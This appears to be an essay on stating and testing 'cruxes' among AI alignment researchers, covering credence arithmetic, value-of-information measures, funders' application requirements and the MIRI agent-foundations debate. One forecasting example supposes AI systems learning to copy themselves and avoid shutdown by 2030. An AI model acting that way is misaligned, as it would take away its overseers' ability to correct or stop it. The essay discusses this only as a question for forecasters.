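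Let B be the claim that interpretability is the better use of the team's year, and let C be the claim Ruth and Daniel wrote down, that within two years interpretability will reveal hidden objectives that behavioural tests miss. Suppose Ruth is 60% sure of C. She would be 95% sure of B if she knew C was true, and 40% sure if she knew C was false, because the team might still learn something useful. Her credence in B is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.73. She is more confident of her plan than of its crux, which breaks Lewis's rule. Yet her credences are consistent, and C is a crux for her in the ordinary sense, since she would give up the plan if she learned that C was false.

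A weaker rule does hold. If learning that C is false would bring you below 50% on B, then P(B) must be less than halfway between P(C) and 1. That limit is 0.8 for both Ruth, who is under it, and Lewis's opponent of taxes, who is over it. To be 90% sure that raising taxes would be bad while only 60% sure of a recession, the opponent would have to be at least 75% sure that it would be bad even without one. The recession is therefore only a consideration for them, on either definition. So Lewis's test can still expose false cruxes, but his version would also flag people like Ruth, who have made no mistake.

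"If you stopped believing C" is also ambiguous, since it could mean learning that C is false or just coming to doubt it. If Ruth's credence in C slipped from 60% to 40%, she would no longer believe it, but she would still be 62% sure of B. She would change sides only if her credence in C fell below about 18%. A critic who raises reasonable doubts about her crux may therefore be surprised that her plan hasn't changed.

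### Agreeing about the crux and still disagreeing

Daniel is much less hopeful about interpretability. Suppose he thinks C is 20% likely, and would be 70% sure of B if C were true and 20% sure of B if C were false.

| Credence | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| In C | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| In B, if C is true | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| In B, if C is false | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| In B, now | 0.73 | 0.30 |

C is a true double crux because they disagree about it and, for each of them, the answer determines which side of 50% they end up on. If they learned the answer today, they would agree on what the team should do.

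They can't learn today whether C is true, so the most they can do is agree on how likely it is. Suppose Ruth persuades Daniel to adopt her 60%. His credence in B rises from 0.30 to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50, which leaves him undecided about the plan, and the gap between his credence and Ruth's shrinks from 0.43 to 0.23. If they had instead agreed on any probability for C between about 18% and 60%, Ruth would still have favoured interpretability and Daniel would still have favoured testing.

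So a double crux need not end a disagreement, even between honest people who reason correctly. In this example, a little under half of the gap came from C. The rest came from their different views of what would follow if C were true or false, which depend on other considerations. Lewis's picture of beliefs with many supports describes their beliefs correctly, even though they share a crux, which he thought would be rare.

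### Value of information

Several of Lewis's critics were already treating cruxes as a matter of degree. Dan wrote that falling from 90% to 60% changes your mind less than falling from 90% to 10%, and compared "crux" to "belief", another word that suggests a sharper boundary than exists. Another commenter gave the example of a group with twelve reasons to order pizza. None of the reasons was decisive, but the group could still identify the one that would shift the odds most if it turned out to be wrong. Lewis did not object to looking for that reason, but he denied that doing so was double crux.

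Value of information makes the graded idea exact. It is how far learning the answer to one question is expected to move your credence in another. One way to calculate it uses squared error, a penalty equal to the square of the distance between your credence and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. At 73%, Ruth expects a penalty of 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.1971. Someone who told her for certain whether B was true would bring that down to zero, so 0.1971 is the most that any information about B could be worth to her. If she learned the truth about C she would move to 95% or 40%, and her expected penalty would fall to 0.1245. C is worth the difference, 0.0726, which is about 37% of the maximum. A shorter formula gives the same result:

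P(C) × P(not-C) × [P(B given C) − P(B given not-C)]².

For Daniel the answer is 0.04 out of a possible 0.21, or 19%. The same double crux is worth about half as much to him, partly because he already feels fairly sure how C will turn out. This is the asymmetry that Lewis described.

The measure can also rank a consideration above a crux. Suppose Ruth is 99% sure that her team will keep its access to the insides of models. Its interpretability plan would be hopeless without that access, so this is a crux even on Lewis's strict definition. But learning the answer would be worth less than 3% of the maximum, because she is already almost certain of it. Suppose she also has no idea whether other teams are already doing enough behavioural testing. If they are, she would be 94% sure of her plan, and if they aren't, 52%. Neither answer would make her switch, so this isn't a crux, yet learning it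 would be worth about 22% of the maximum. If she and Daniel had an hour for only one of these questions, they should choose the second.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has applied value of information to disagreements about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines it in much the same way, as how much a person can expect an answer to shift their beliefs. The paper calls a question a crux if it scores well on this measure, whether or not the answer would make anyone change sides. An event that would cause a huge update but is very unlikely scores badly, and the paper calls it a "red flag" instead. Readers used to CFAR's definition can therefore easily misread the results.

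Their formula differs from squared error as well. They score a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, and measure how much you would expect that score to improve if you learned the answer. If your credence moves from q to p, the expected improvement, judged by your new credence, is

p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

They calculate this for both cases, C true and C false, and weight each result by how likely you think that case is. They chose logarithms because many of their forecasters gave very low probabilities, and they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Squared error counts the change from 15% to 18% 900 times as heavily as the other, while the logarithmic formula counts it only about nine times as heavily.

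Someone who is almost certain has little left to learn, so raw scores are hard to compare between people. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conditional Trees* that the highest possible score is the entropy of the main question, a standard measure of how uncertain you are about it. Dividing the score by the entropy gives the share of your uncertainty that you expect the answer to remove. For Ruth this is 33%, close to the 37% from squared error. Most questions have a much smaller share. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She would move to 28% if AI systems learn to copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030, and to 15.7% if they don't. They call this question relatively informative, though she should expect the answer to remove only about 2% of her uncertainty.

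Value of information concerns one person at a time. To compare two people, Rosenberg and colleagues use value of discrimination, which is how much learning the answer is expected to reduce their disagreement. They measure disagreement by how much each person would gain, in logarithmic score, from adopting the other's credence if the other were right, and they subtract the disagreement expected after the answer from the disagreement now. Because the two people may disagree about how likely C is, the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means that the answer should bring them together (a "convergent" crux), and a negative one that it should drive them apart (a "divergent" crux, for which CFAR has no term).

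For Ruth and Daniel the compromise credence in C is 38%, and learning the answer would remove about 59% of their disagreement on this measure. In percentage points, the gap would shrink by about half, from 43 to about 22. Rosenberg and colleagues also describe an almost perfect case. Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. Learning whether the growth happened would remove over 99% of their disagreement, because they differ about almost nothing except whether it will happen. But Ruth is at least 20 points more favourable to interpretability than Daniel whichever way C turns out, and they would have to discuss something other than C to find out why.

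## What researchers are asked to state, and the argument for asking

Ruth and Daniel can question each other until they find out why they disagree. People who read a researcher's published cruxes usually can't question the researcher, so they rely heavily on what the researcher chose to write down. Alignment researchers have no agreed format for stating cruxes. Some publish a chain of beliefs with a probability for each, and others post a single open question.

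### One researcher's list, and a reply

In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Buck Shlegeris (2020), who worked at MIRI, explained his choice of work to a student effective altruism group at Stanford. He gave the argument that had persuaded him, whether or not it should persuade others. As a teenager he had accepted a much shorter argument, that powerful AI would transform the world and nobody knew how to align it, so some people should work on that. He later saw how much this left out. For instance, AI safety would hardly matter if AI were 500 years away and whole-brain emulation (running a scanned human brain on a computer) were 20 years away. He recommended writing out every step of the argument, with a question mark wherever you have no answer.

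His own steps concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a machine that can do every kind of intellectual work people do.

| Belief | Credence |
|---|---|
| AGI would be a big deal if it arrived in a world like this one | 95% |
| AGI is plausibly less than 50 years away, and is the next big deal | 60% |
| People can do good by thinking ahead about AGI | 70% |
| Developers will use good alignment solutions | 70% |
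| His own research is the good kind | 50% |

Each figure is conditional on the beliefs above it being true, so their product, about 14%, is roughly the chance that Shlegeris's research helps in the way he describes. He noted afterwards that this was somewhat lower than his actual enthusiasm for the work. The two needn't match, since a 14% chance of reducing an existential risk might well be worth a career. Each belief can still be a crux for the decision, because he would have much less reason to continue if he learned it was false.

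He defined a "big deal" as something that makes it foolish to plan concretely for what comes after, like an alien invasion due next year. He said he would give AI safety a lower priority if he thought whole-brain emulation was coming first, and would rethink his life plans if he learned that AGI couldn't arrive within 50 years. He based his estimate of the timing on Laplace's law of succession, which gives the chance of something that has never happened based on how long people have been trying. After 60 years without success, the formula gives a 1 in 62 chance of success in the following year and, by his reckoning, about 40% over the next 50 years. He raised this to about 70% because many more able young people were entering the field than ten years before.

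Shlegeris could say almost nothing about his own research, since MIRI didn't disclose its work by default. But his belief about that research was the one most worth checking, because learning that it was true would have doubled the 14% to 28%, while learning for certain that AGI would be a big deal would have raised the 14% only to about 15%.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied in a comment that the beliefs about AGI's importance and timing were cruxes for him too, but the other three were not. On Shlegeris's list, research is valuable because it might solve the technical problem. Shah also valued it for training people who could work on the problem later, with better evidence about what powerful AI would look like. He thought it could earn safety researchers enough credibility that AI developers would listen to them, and show which systems are risky, which would make developers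 less likely to build those systems. So he would still have had reasons to continue even if persuaded that no technical question answered in 2020 would make AGI safer.

Shlegeris had himself listed field-building among his "lame meta reasons" for starting early, so he and Shah seem to have differed mainly over how much such benefits count. One short comment was enough to show this, which is a point in favour of publishing the list. But Shah's answer also makes an agenda harder to criticise, because research can train people even if its central idea is wrong. Almost any agenda could claim that benefit, so it doesn't help anyone choose between Ruth's plan and Daniel's.

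### Open calls and collections

*List your AI X-Risk cruxes!*, a LessWrong post, invited everyone to contribute their cruxes. To qualify, a proposition must be one you think at least 5% likely to be true and at least 5% likely to be false, and your estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI must shift by at least 5% depending on the answer. This bar is low enough that many propositions that qualify are only considerations. For someone whose estimate is near 50%, learning the answer to a question that only just qualifies would be worth about 0.05% of the maximum by the squared-error measure.

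The replies vary greatly in how useful they are to a reader. One contributor gave six claims, with a credence for each, and said how most of them affected their views. For instance, they were 90% sure that training a system from scratch with rare rewards would mostly keep failing to produce general reasoning, and said their estimate of catastrophe would "jump a lot" if this was false. Another listed "How well RL alignment will generalize" (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward) without saying how well they expected it to.

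Most of these cruxes concern how likely a catastrophe is, which may have little bearing on what anyone should work on. But one contributor, who thought mechanistic interpretability was doomed, named a crux for that agenda. They might reconsider if a tool that explained one GPT model's behaviour could do the same for its successor "without significant work". Ruth and Daniel could use this crux with little change.

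Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Crux List* is a much longer list of questions on which changing your mind could plausibly change how likely you think catastrophe is. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked readers to add more, "with or without saying what your answers are". The list is useful for finding questions you hadn't thought of, but it doesn't show which ones matter to a particular researcher. The Unjournal instead works from what individuals have written. It labels each post in its record by how explicitly the author frames the uncertainty, rates how easily somebody could evaluate the question, and where possible rewrites the crux as a question for evaluators.

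### What a full statement contains

To use a researcher's crux, a reader needs to know the belief, how confident the researcher is in it, what evidence would change the researcher's mind, and what they would then do instead.

Suppose Ruth writes on her team's website that her main crux is "whether interpretability scales". Readers can't tell what it has to scale to, or by when. They don't know whether she is nearly certain of success or is taking a gamble. No experiment would count against her, because she could always say that the methods will scale later. Readers also don't know whether she would move to behavioural testing or leave the field if she changed her mind.

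She could have written this:

> I study models' internals because I expect interpretability to reveal, within two years, hidden objectives that behavioural tests miss. I am 60% sure of this. If researchers planted objectives in several models, and studying the internals revealed nothing the tests had missed, my confidence would fall to 30%. If a second, independent team got the same result, it would fall to about 11% and I would spend next year on behavioural testing.

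Ruth needs both stages because she gives up her plan only if her credence in the crux drops below about 18%. To move her that far, a single result would have to be nearly seven times as likely if the crux were false as if it were true. Researchers who name evidence but don't say how far it would move them may not have committed to anything.

Real statements usually do better on some of these points than on others. Shlegeris gave credences and named movement-building for effective altruism as something he might do instead. But his description of AGI's timing as "plausibly soonish" misled one reader, who took it to mean that AGI would probably come within a few decades and so doubted it. Another commenter replied that they would change their own position only if the chance of AGI within 50 years were below about 10%, and the reader agreed that this made sense. Shlegeris had said how likely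 he thought AGI was, but hadn't given the probability below which he would stop his work.

It can also be hard to say what evidence would count against a claim. The contributor with six claims was 95% sure that turning language models into agents was easy, and that nobody had a good way to stop people misusing models they could download, but added, "I'm not even sure what the shape of this being false would be". The open call didn't ask what people would do differently, and the contributors focused on their forecasts.

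Crux statements also go out of date. Shlegeris expected that within a year he would think many of the things he had said were dumb. His 50-year limit was a serious test in 2020, when he thought there was about a 30% chance that AGI would take longer. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) reported that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. For anyone who agreed, the 50-year condition was no longer much of a test.

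### What funders and training programmes ask for

Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research through that request. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. The funder warned that it might later ask them to connect their proposals to its own concerns, such as that safety techniques might stop working once AI far exceeds human ability.

Coefficient Giving's *TAIS RFP Research Areas*, the detailed guide to the same programme, set stricter requirements for what it called moonshots, meaning entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligent AI. To be eligible, applicants had to explain "why your agenda would meaningfully reduce risk if it goes well". They also had to make a strong case that the agenda's central problems were tractable. They could do both without stating a crux. The phrase "if it goes well" calls for a description of success,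 and an applicant could write an excellent one without naming any belief that would make them stop if it proved false.

AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which small teams spend three months on a project, comes closer. In *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp*, for the January to April 2026 round, the organisers' first criterion is the theory of change, another name for a theory of impact. They ask, "If your project succeeds, can you tell us how this makes the world safer?" In an undated proposal template, they also suggest stating what must be true of AGI or human society for the theory to work, and giving a backup plan. They post accepted plans on the programme's website. But the template's suggestions are for applicants who are unsure what to write, and they include nothing about credences. The backup plan is for a project that runs into trouble, which can happen even if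 all its assumptions are true.

Manifund, a platform where people post funding requests publicly, asks applicants for the "most likely causes and outcomes if this project fails". A research organisation whose leaders include Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson answered that it might miss crucial considerations or choose the wrong frames for its research. That is candid, but it would be true of almost any research group. Another applicant, whose paper had already been accepted, answered that the project "has so far been a success". Asking about failure evidently doesn't guarantee an answer that contains a crux.

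MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, asks for much of their reasoning after admitting them. According to *Apply to MATS 8.0*, participants write a research plan with a theory of change and a threat model, which is an account of how AI might cause harm. In its guidance for participants, MATS says that applying to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, also involves thinking about both. In the same guidance, MATS says that progressing to the programme's extension depends mainly on a mentor's assessment rather than on the plan. Applicants for the group that starts in January 2027 answer questions specific to each mentor's stream, and may need to submit a research proposal for a few streams.

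The pressure on researchers to state cruxes therefore depends on the setting. People on LessWrong welcome such statements but don't require them. Some funders expect an explanation but don't insist on one. ARM Fund, which funds work on AI risk, says in *Our grantmaking process* that it is "most excited" about a clear theory of change but will support a promising project with a vaguer case. Where an explanation is compulsory, as it was for moonshots, applicants have to give a theory of change, which is less than a crux statement. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, went a little further by including among its criteria "reasoning transparency" and whether applicants had identified the main ways their project could fail. But the programme mainly funded policy and strategy work, and it left failure modes mostly to the full application.

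### The argument in five premises

The reasons people give for public crux-stating fit together into one argument, which needs five premises:

1. A research agenda rests on a few beliefs.
2. Researchers can identify those beliefs.
3. Publishing them helps other people find and test the disagreement.
4. Researchers or funders act on the result.
5. Assessors respond to the content of a statement and not to its delivery.

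If all five are true, the norm should lead to better choices of research. If nobody acts on what they learn, it produces interesting reading but no better choices, and if assessors mostly reward good presentation, it could make their choices worse.

The best reason to think that agendas rest on a few beliefs is that a theory of change, unlike Lewis's opinions about God and taxation, fails if any one of its beliefs is false. Shlegeris's research helps in the way he describes only if every belief on his list is true, and great confidence in one can't make up for another being false. Still, Shah describes other benefits of the same work, which give it more than one theory of change, and Mowshowitz reports that his list failed to converge on a few core questions.

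Researchers also seem able to find the links when they try. Shlegeris found gaps in an argument he had accepted for years. When a student objected that discoveries are useless unless people adopt them, Shlegeris said he was "happy to call this crux four". Training may help too. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that participants rated their improvement at constructing a theory of change at 1.25 points out of 10 on average, and that alumni gave their research plans a median mark of 76 out of 100. But self-ratings are weak evidence, and a well-constructed theory may not be what drives someone's choice. Coefficient Giving allowed for the difficulty by offering moonshot applicants planning grants of three or six months, partly so they could write about their proposals in more depth.

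Publication lets readers notice what the researcher missed, as Shah did. Coefficient Giving offered to fund discussions of existing agendas that cover how each could reduce risk, what intermediate progress that would take, and the reasons for optimism or pessimism. Its examples include Redwood Research's defence of AI control and several critiques of interpretability. Stating the intermediate progress is particularly useful because outsiders can check it long before anyone knows whether the agenda has worked. Opponents may still fail to address each other's arguments after publishing them.

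*Manifund 2025 Regrants* gives a further argument for openness, which is that early public comments by Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd probably helped Timaeus, a research group, raise more money elsewhere. The later funder may have learned something from their reasons. It may instead have just noticed who was recommending the group, and the piece does list "social proof" among the benefits.

Funders can readily act on what they learn because they make new decisions with every grant. Coefficient Giving suggests a useful test for governance research, which is whether any of its most plausible outcomes would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. The same test would exclude a crux whose answer would not change any budget. Donors could also compare organisations that share a theory of change. *GiveWell for AI Safety* explores this idea, borrowing from the charity evaluator GiveWell, but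 its author had spent only about 20 hours on it and expected to write something quite different after 100. Among researchers, Shlegeris told his audience that he used this kind of thinking when considering whether to change jobs, though people who state cruxes may not always follow them.

Shlegeris didn't use it to choose technical problems. For those, he mostly relied on Nate Soares, who ran MIRI and whom he considered very good at thinking through general questions. He once had to choose between MIRI and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wanted people with machine-learning skills. Shlegeris's skills suited MIRI better, so he asked himself who was likely to be right about which work was important. He thought Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano were all much smarter than he was, and two of them were at MIRI. "That's two to one," he told the students. By 2020 he had moved towards Christiano's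 view in many ways, but he stayed at MIRI because he was better suited to its work.

None of this is in the five beliefs, and it came out only because students asked. It is probably the best illustration of why people want reasons stated. Deference can be sensible for someone who can't judge the technical questions, and Shlegeris recommends writing down where you defer. But others can't allow for deference they don't know about. If ten researchers join an agenda because they all trust the same person, a funder could mistake that person's judgment for ten independent ones.

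When applicants don't state their reasons, assessors have little to go on except status and track record. Stating them gives an unknown applicant something else to offer. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* invites people whom "traditional pipelines may overlook", particularly those who can demonstrate strong reasoning. Delivery may still sway assessors and give fluent applicants an unfair advantage, but the argument for the norm holds as long as assessors learn more about an agenda from a stated reason, even a clumsy one, than from the applicant's reputation.

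Some programmes try to reduce that advantage. AI Safety Camp's organisers comment on each proposal and judge only the revised version, and they guaranteed a call to everyone who applied on time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives similar help at a later stage. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101, and worked with the shortlisted applicants to "sharpen their theory of change" before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. About 700 applicants were not shortlisted, so a good idea in a poor first draft could have been rejected before anyone helped to improve it. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, required "a track record of clear writing on complex topics" for conceptual research. This makes sense when the product is an essay, but it would exclude someone who had found an important crux and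 had never written well.

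## Attempts to find the crux between alignment researchers

Alignment researchers have often tried publicly to find the crux of a disagreement. The best-documented attempt concerns agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical research on ideal reasoning. Over about five years, critics and defenders of the work, most of whom were familiar with the idea of a crux, proposed several possible cruxes and rejected most of them.

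### Dewey's doubts

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety at the time, explained in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017) why he doubted that the core of agent foundations would help much. This research aims to describe the basics of reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. One of its topics is logical uncertainty, which is how to assign probabilities to facts that follow from what you already believe but would take too long to work out. Another is how an agent should make decisions when its surroundings contain copies of it or other agents that can predict it.

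Dewey first had to establish why MIRI thought this was so important. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write detailed arguments for the work, partly in conversation with MIRI. None of these arguments persuaded him or seemed to capture MIRI's views well, so he used a simpler one in his and Karnofsky's own words. Advanced AI will have enormous effects, and past some point people may be unable to intervene. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic. Somebody should therefore work out such an account first.

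He agreed with much of this but had three doubts. He could find no case where anyone had used a complete set of axioms to explain or fix a problem in a working AI system. Few AI researchers had come to advocate the work, even among those he thought most thoughtful about the risks. And he saw more promise in training AI on human examples and feedback to reason as people do, an idea he took largely from Christiano.

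Dewey thought there was about a 20% chance that MIRI's work would significantly help people build aligned AI if it matured and little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for other research, and considered the lower figure the relevant one for decisions. His estimate would have been lower still if he hadn't respected MIRI's researchers, who were much more optimistic.

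He also described what could change his mind. He thought his credence was most likely to rise through attempts to apply such axioms to existing AI systems. If learning from humans turned out to have serious problems, he would be more hopeful about MIRI's approach but less hopeful about technical alignment as a whole. He said he didn't know how many new advocates among AI researchers it would take to change his mind. He favoured supporting the work at roughly its existing scale and was ambivalent about funding its growth. Few crux statements are this detailed, though he didn't say what credence would change his recommendation.

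Dewey couldn't say where he and MIRI disagreed. MIRI might be more confident than he was that its theories would apply to early advanced AI. But he thought the real difference might be about how well other alignment research would do, or about strategic questions he hadn't discussed.

Soares replied in the comments that Dewey's published summary was decent, but he made two corrections that 100 hours of mostly private effort had apparently missed. First, he thought most serious design flaws were more likely to produce a system that didn't work, or one so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to use it, than to cause a catastrophe. He worried more about small early choices that make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to a decision in the 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. Second,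 he put less weight than Dewey had on problems that nobody can foresee, because MIRI had particular kinds of failure in mind. This surprised a commenter who had thought that MIRI didn't choose its problems that way. Soares explained that MIRI expected each piece of theory to help with many kinds of failure.

Another commenter suggested that Christiano's approach might look better in Dewey's comparison only because fewer people had criticised it, and estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much discussion online. Christiano accepted the basic point, but answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise easily and that many of their problems would eventually come up for MIRI too. This exchange was probably more relevant to Dewey's conclusion than any argument about axioms, because it concerned the belief that had halved his credence.

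### "Realism about rationality"

In 2018 Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, suggested a deeper source of the disagreement, which he called "realism about rationality". Roughly, a realist thinks there is a neat and exact theory of ideal reasoning to be found. Ngo contrasted momentum, which physicists can define precisely, with evolutionary fitness, which is a useful idea although nobody can write down the fitness function of a real organism. MIRI's mathematics has a good chance of describing real reasoners if rationality resembles momentum, but may never do so if it resembles fitness.

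Realism about rationality looked like a good crux because this single belief could explain why able people valued the same theorems so differently. But Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, later wrote that it wasn't his crux. He thought rationality was more like fitness than like momentum, and didn't expect that becoming a firm anti-realist would change his view of the research much. Biologists have learned a great deal from the theory of evolution even though fitness is hard to define precisely, and he wanted something comparable for reasoning. He suspected that other people who called realism their crux were mistaken. He added that if many readers had come to think realism was important, Ngo's post had quite plausibly made the discussion worse.

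Shah then tried to work out what Demski's reasons were, if not realism. He listed three claims that MIRI seemed to believe:

1. People can learn more than they now know about ideal reasoning.
2. This knowledge will let them build AI that they understand better than today's.
3. It will come in time to affect real systems.

Shah accepted the first, partly accepted the second and rejected the third. Demski was also pessimistic about the third, but he worked as if it were true because he was even more pessimistic about aligning AI without such knowledge. Dewey had similarly wondered in 2017 whether the dispute was really about the alternatives to MIRI's research.

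Shah and Demski then discussed the second claim, where Shah thought they differed most. He argued that people can build complicated things only from parts whose behaviour they can predict very precisely. Someone who adds two numbers in Python needn't think about what the hardware is doing, because the answer is almost always right. A roughly right theory, he thought, can guide you on closely related questions, but you can't build further theories on it. Demski had a different model of how to become confident, taken from computer security, where you look for an argument that depends on very few assumptions, each very likely, and don't need an exact model of the attacker.

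During this exchange, Shah described the question of whether rationality has something like a theory of evolution waiting to be discovered as "a crux between you and me," then edited his comment to retract the word "crux." Being persuaded that it does would have been a significant update for him, but it wouldn't have changed his mind about whether extra work of MIRI's kind was worth more than the alternatives, so it was a strong consideration rather than a crux. Shah noticed the mistake himself, but readers can't rely on other people to do the same when they state their cruxes.

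Daniel Filan came closest to accepting Ngo's proposal. He expected a theory of reasoning with limited resources to be about as neat as electromagnetism. If he learned otherwise, he would become more interested in experiments on deep learning and less in mathematical theories of learning. A commenter who preferred the comparison with evolutionary fitness couldn't see why the difference should matter so much. Filan explained that he had imagined an alternative much vaguer than evolutionary theory, where theories of rationality could be only about as precise as theories of liberalism or explanations of why England industrialised first. The commenter agreed that this would make a big difference. They had disagreed about whether the belief was a crux because each had pictured a different way for it to be false.

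Filan was also uncomfortable with how the discussion had developed. Two months earlier he had mentioned that he tended to think in a certain way. Someone then asked him what this was a crux for, and others asked why particular details mattered, as if he had proposed a thesis for debate. One reader asked how many people considered realism their own crux and how many thought it was somebody else's. The request was sensible because Filan, who came nearest to claiming the crux, had interned at MIRI but didn't work there or do research on agent foundations, the work the crux was supposed to explain.

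Ngo accepted Demski's criticism and revised his position. He had conflated understanding how intelligence functions with understanding what it is, and had thought MIRI was attempting the first. He now thought it was attempting the second, but by studying perfect reasoners, and he doubted that "perfect rationality" makes any more sense than "perfect fitness". Demski partly agreed, but thought agent foundations had inherited the perfect reasoner from older decision theory and was trying to make it more realistic. Ngo still doubted that the perfect reasoner was a good place to start. Their disagreement was now narrower, much clearer, and mostly about method.

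### Several cases, each with its own crux

In 2020 Issa Rice tried to summarise the public debate and found it unclear what people disagreed about. Rice therefore described three possible arguments for the work, each of which a critic would have to answer differently.

| Case for the work | What the theory has to do | What a critic can deny |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming less confused | Clarify ideas such as reasoning about what would have happened otherwise; it need not be exact | That an inexact theory helps to align real systems |
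| Building an agent | Let people build at least one AI that they understand from the ground up | That an exact theory exists, or that anyone could use it |
| Predicting agents | Show roughly how any AI will behave, however people built it | That so general a theory exists, or that it would help |

Rice used "exact theory" to mean one that stays reliable across at least two steps. Agent foundations has to cover two steps, from the theory to machine learning and from machine learning to AGI. This is a more general form of Shah's argument about stacking theories, and Shah's main objection to the first case was that inexact theories can't stay reliable across both steps.

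Rice and Manheim (2022) turned the summary into a paper, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*. They found no MIRI researcher who had made the third case, although Dewey and others seemed to be criticising it. John Wentworth, a researcher who wanted a theory that could predict any agent, thought this goal was sufficient but not necessary to justify the work, so even for him it wasn't clearly a crux. A critic could have refuted the third case without giving anyone at MIRI a reason to change course.

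Ngo commented on Rice's summary that he had criticised the research a couple of times and later realised that his objection wasn't aimed at a crux for the people doing it. He blamed this partly on the lack of a clearly stated position, which left critics to work out the view before they could rebut it. He also placed himself in Rice's first case, saying he was enthusiastic about becoming less confused but wanted to use more cognitive science and less logic.

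Rice and Manheim summarised the strong claim, that agent foundations is the most promising work in alignment, as a logical formula:

A and M and (I or (F and U) or P).

A is the claim that AI safety matters, and M is the claim that safety research based on machine learning is unlikely to succeed. I is the claim that an inexact theory would help. F is the claim that people can find an exact theory, and U is the claim that they can use it. P is the claim that they can find a theory that predicts any agent.

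The formula helps to explain why Ngo's proposal failed. Realism about rationality is close to F, and F matters only to someone who rejects I. Demski thought that becoming less confused would help even without an exact theory, so he could give up F and keep his conclusion. But anyone who accepts the strong claim on these grounds would have to abandon it if M were false, so M is a better candidate for MIRI's crux than anything in the brackets.

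M still wasn't a double crux with Dewey. He had already assumed that little other alignment research would take place when he gave his 20% estimate, so persuading him of M would have roughly doubled his credence and left him thinking that MIRI's work would probably not help much. Lewis saw the same asymmetry in his bet with Shulman.

The formula may also be incomplete. One commenter on Rice's summary suggested starting from everything people must know to build an aligned AI and subtracting what mainstream researchers will discover anyway. The top priority would then be whichever remaining questions somebody can begin to answer now. Agent foundations could come first even if none of Rice's three cases is right. The formula also omits Wei Dai's worry that such work might do harm by making AI more capable sooner. Rice and Manheim report that Dai gave this as a reason for stopping his own research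 on decision theory. So at least one person changed his work because of a belief he had stated publicly, though it was not one of the cruxes the others had been debating.

Rice and Manheim described the arguments without trying to settle them. A newcomer in 2022 could find out which arguments Demski, Ngo, Shah and Dewey each accepted, which would have been very hard in 2017. But nobody had found a belief that both sides called their crux.

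MIRI has since moved away from agent foundations. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), it had become "increasingly pessimistic" that such work would produce significant results in time. That is the third claim on Shah's list. Demski had already doubted it without changing his mind about the work, but the doubt seems to have been decisive for MIRI. The debate had therefore raised MIRI's apparent crux years earlier, though nobody identified it as one.

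### MIRI's conversations of 2021

In late 2021 MIRI held a series of written conversations between Yudkowsky and researchers who were more optimistic than he was, and published the logs. One of them, with Ngo, returned to the question of whether abstract theories of reasoning can predict anything. Yudkowsky expected powerful AI to be "consequentialist", meaning that it would plan by thinking through outcomes, obstacles and ways round them. Ngo couldn't tell whether this idea was precise enough to make predictions. He compared himself to someone hearing the investor George Soros explain events by Soros's own theory of markets. Since he couldn't inspect Yudkowsky's theory directly, he asked for surprising predictions that it had made in advance. Yudkowsky thought that was the wrong test. He argued that people are right to use probability theory even though it hasn't led to a discovery like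 that of Neptune, which astronomers found using Newton's theory of gravity.

Shah drafted a summary of the conversation for a newsletter. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) includes the draft in emails published with the last log. In the draft, Shah introduced Yudkowsky's "main argument" for expecting a catastrophe. Yudkowsky asked people to stop using that phrase unless he had used it himself, because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions and would have emphasised different points with someone else.

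Shah agreed to change the wording but still wanted to know how much Yudkowsky's pessimism depended on the argument. Refuting it might make a big difference, or almost none if it was one of several independent lines of reasoning. Shah was in effect asking whether the argument was a crux, which he couldn't tell even though he had read the whole debate closely enough to summarise it.

Shah attributed his greater optimism to three disagreements with Yudkowsky. He thought imperfect safety measures might hold until AI could help end the danger, and that an AI's goals might turn out good enough without much effort. He also expected developers to coordinate on avoiding the riskiest actions. The first disagreement depended partly on whether AI could improve alignment research before it became dangerous, which Shah called "a major crux" and wished the debate had spent more time on. Yudkowsky thought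 any AI able to make such a difference would be dangerous because the work itself was so powerful. Shah expected AI to progress smoothly from shallow rules of thumb to real planning, and believed Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

Publishing the debate helped only afterwards, when Shah, who hadn't taken part, picked out a question that the debaters had raised and then largely left. Yudkowsky thought such debates made little progress because optimists describe their plans too abstractly. In his view, they imagine a very powerful AI when asked whether the plan would work, and a harmless one when asked whether it is safe. He wanted them to say exactly what the AI would do. CFAR asks for the same thing when it tells people to operationalise a disagreement, although Yudkowsky was confident that the result would support his side.

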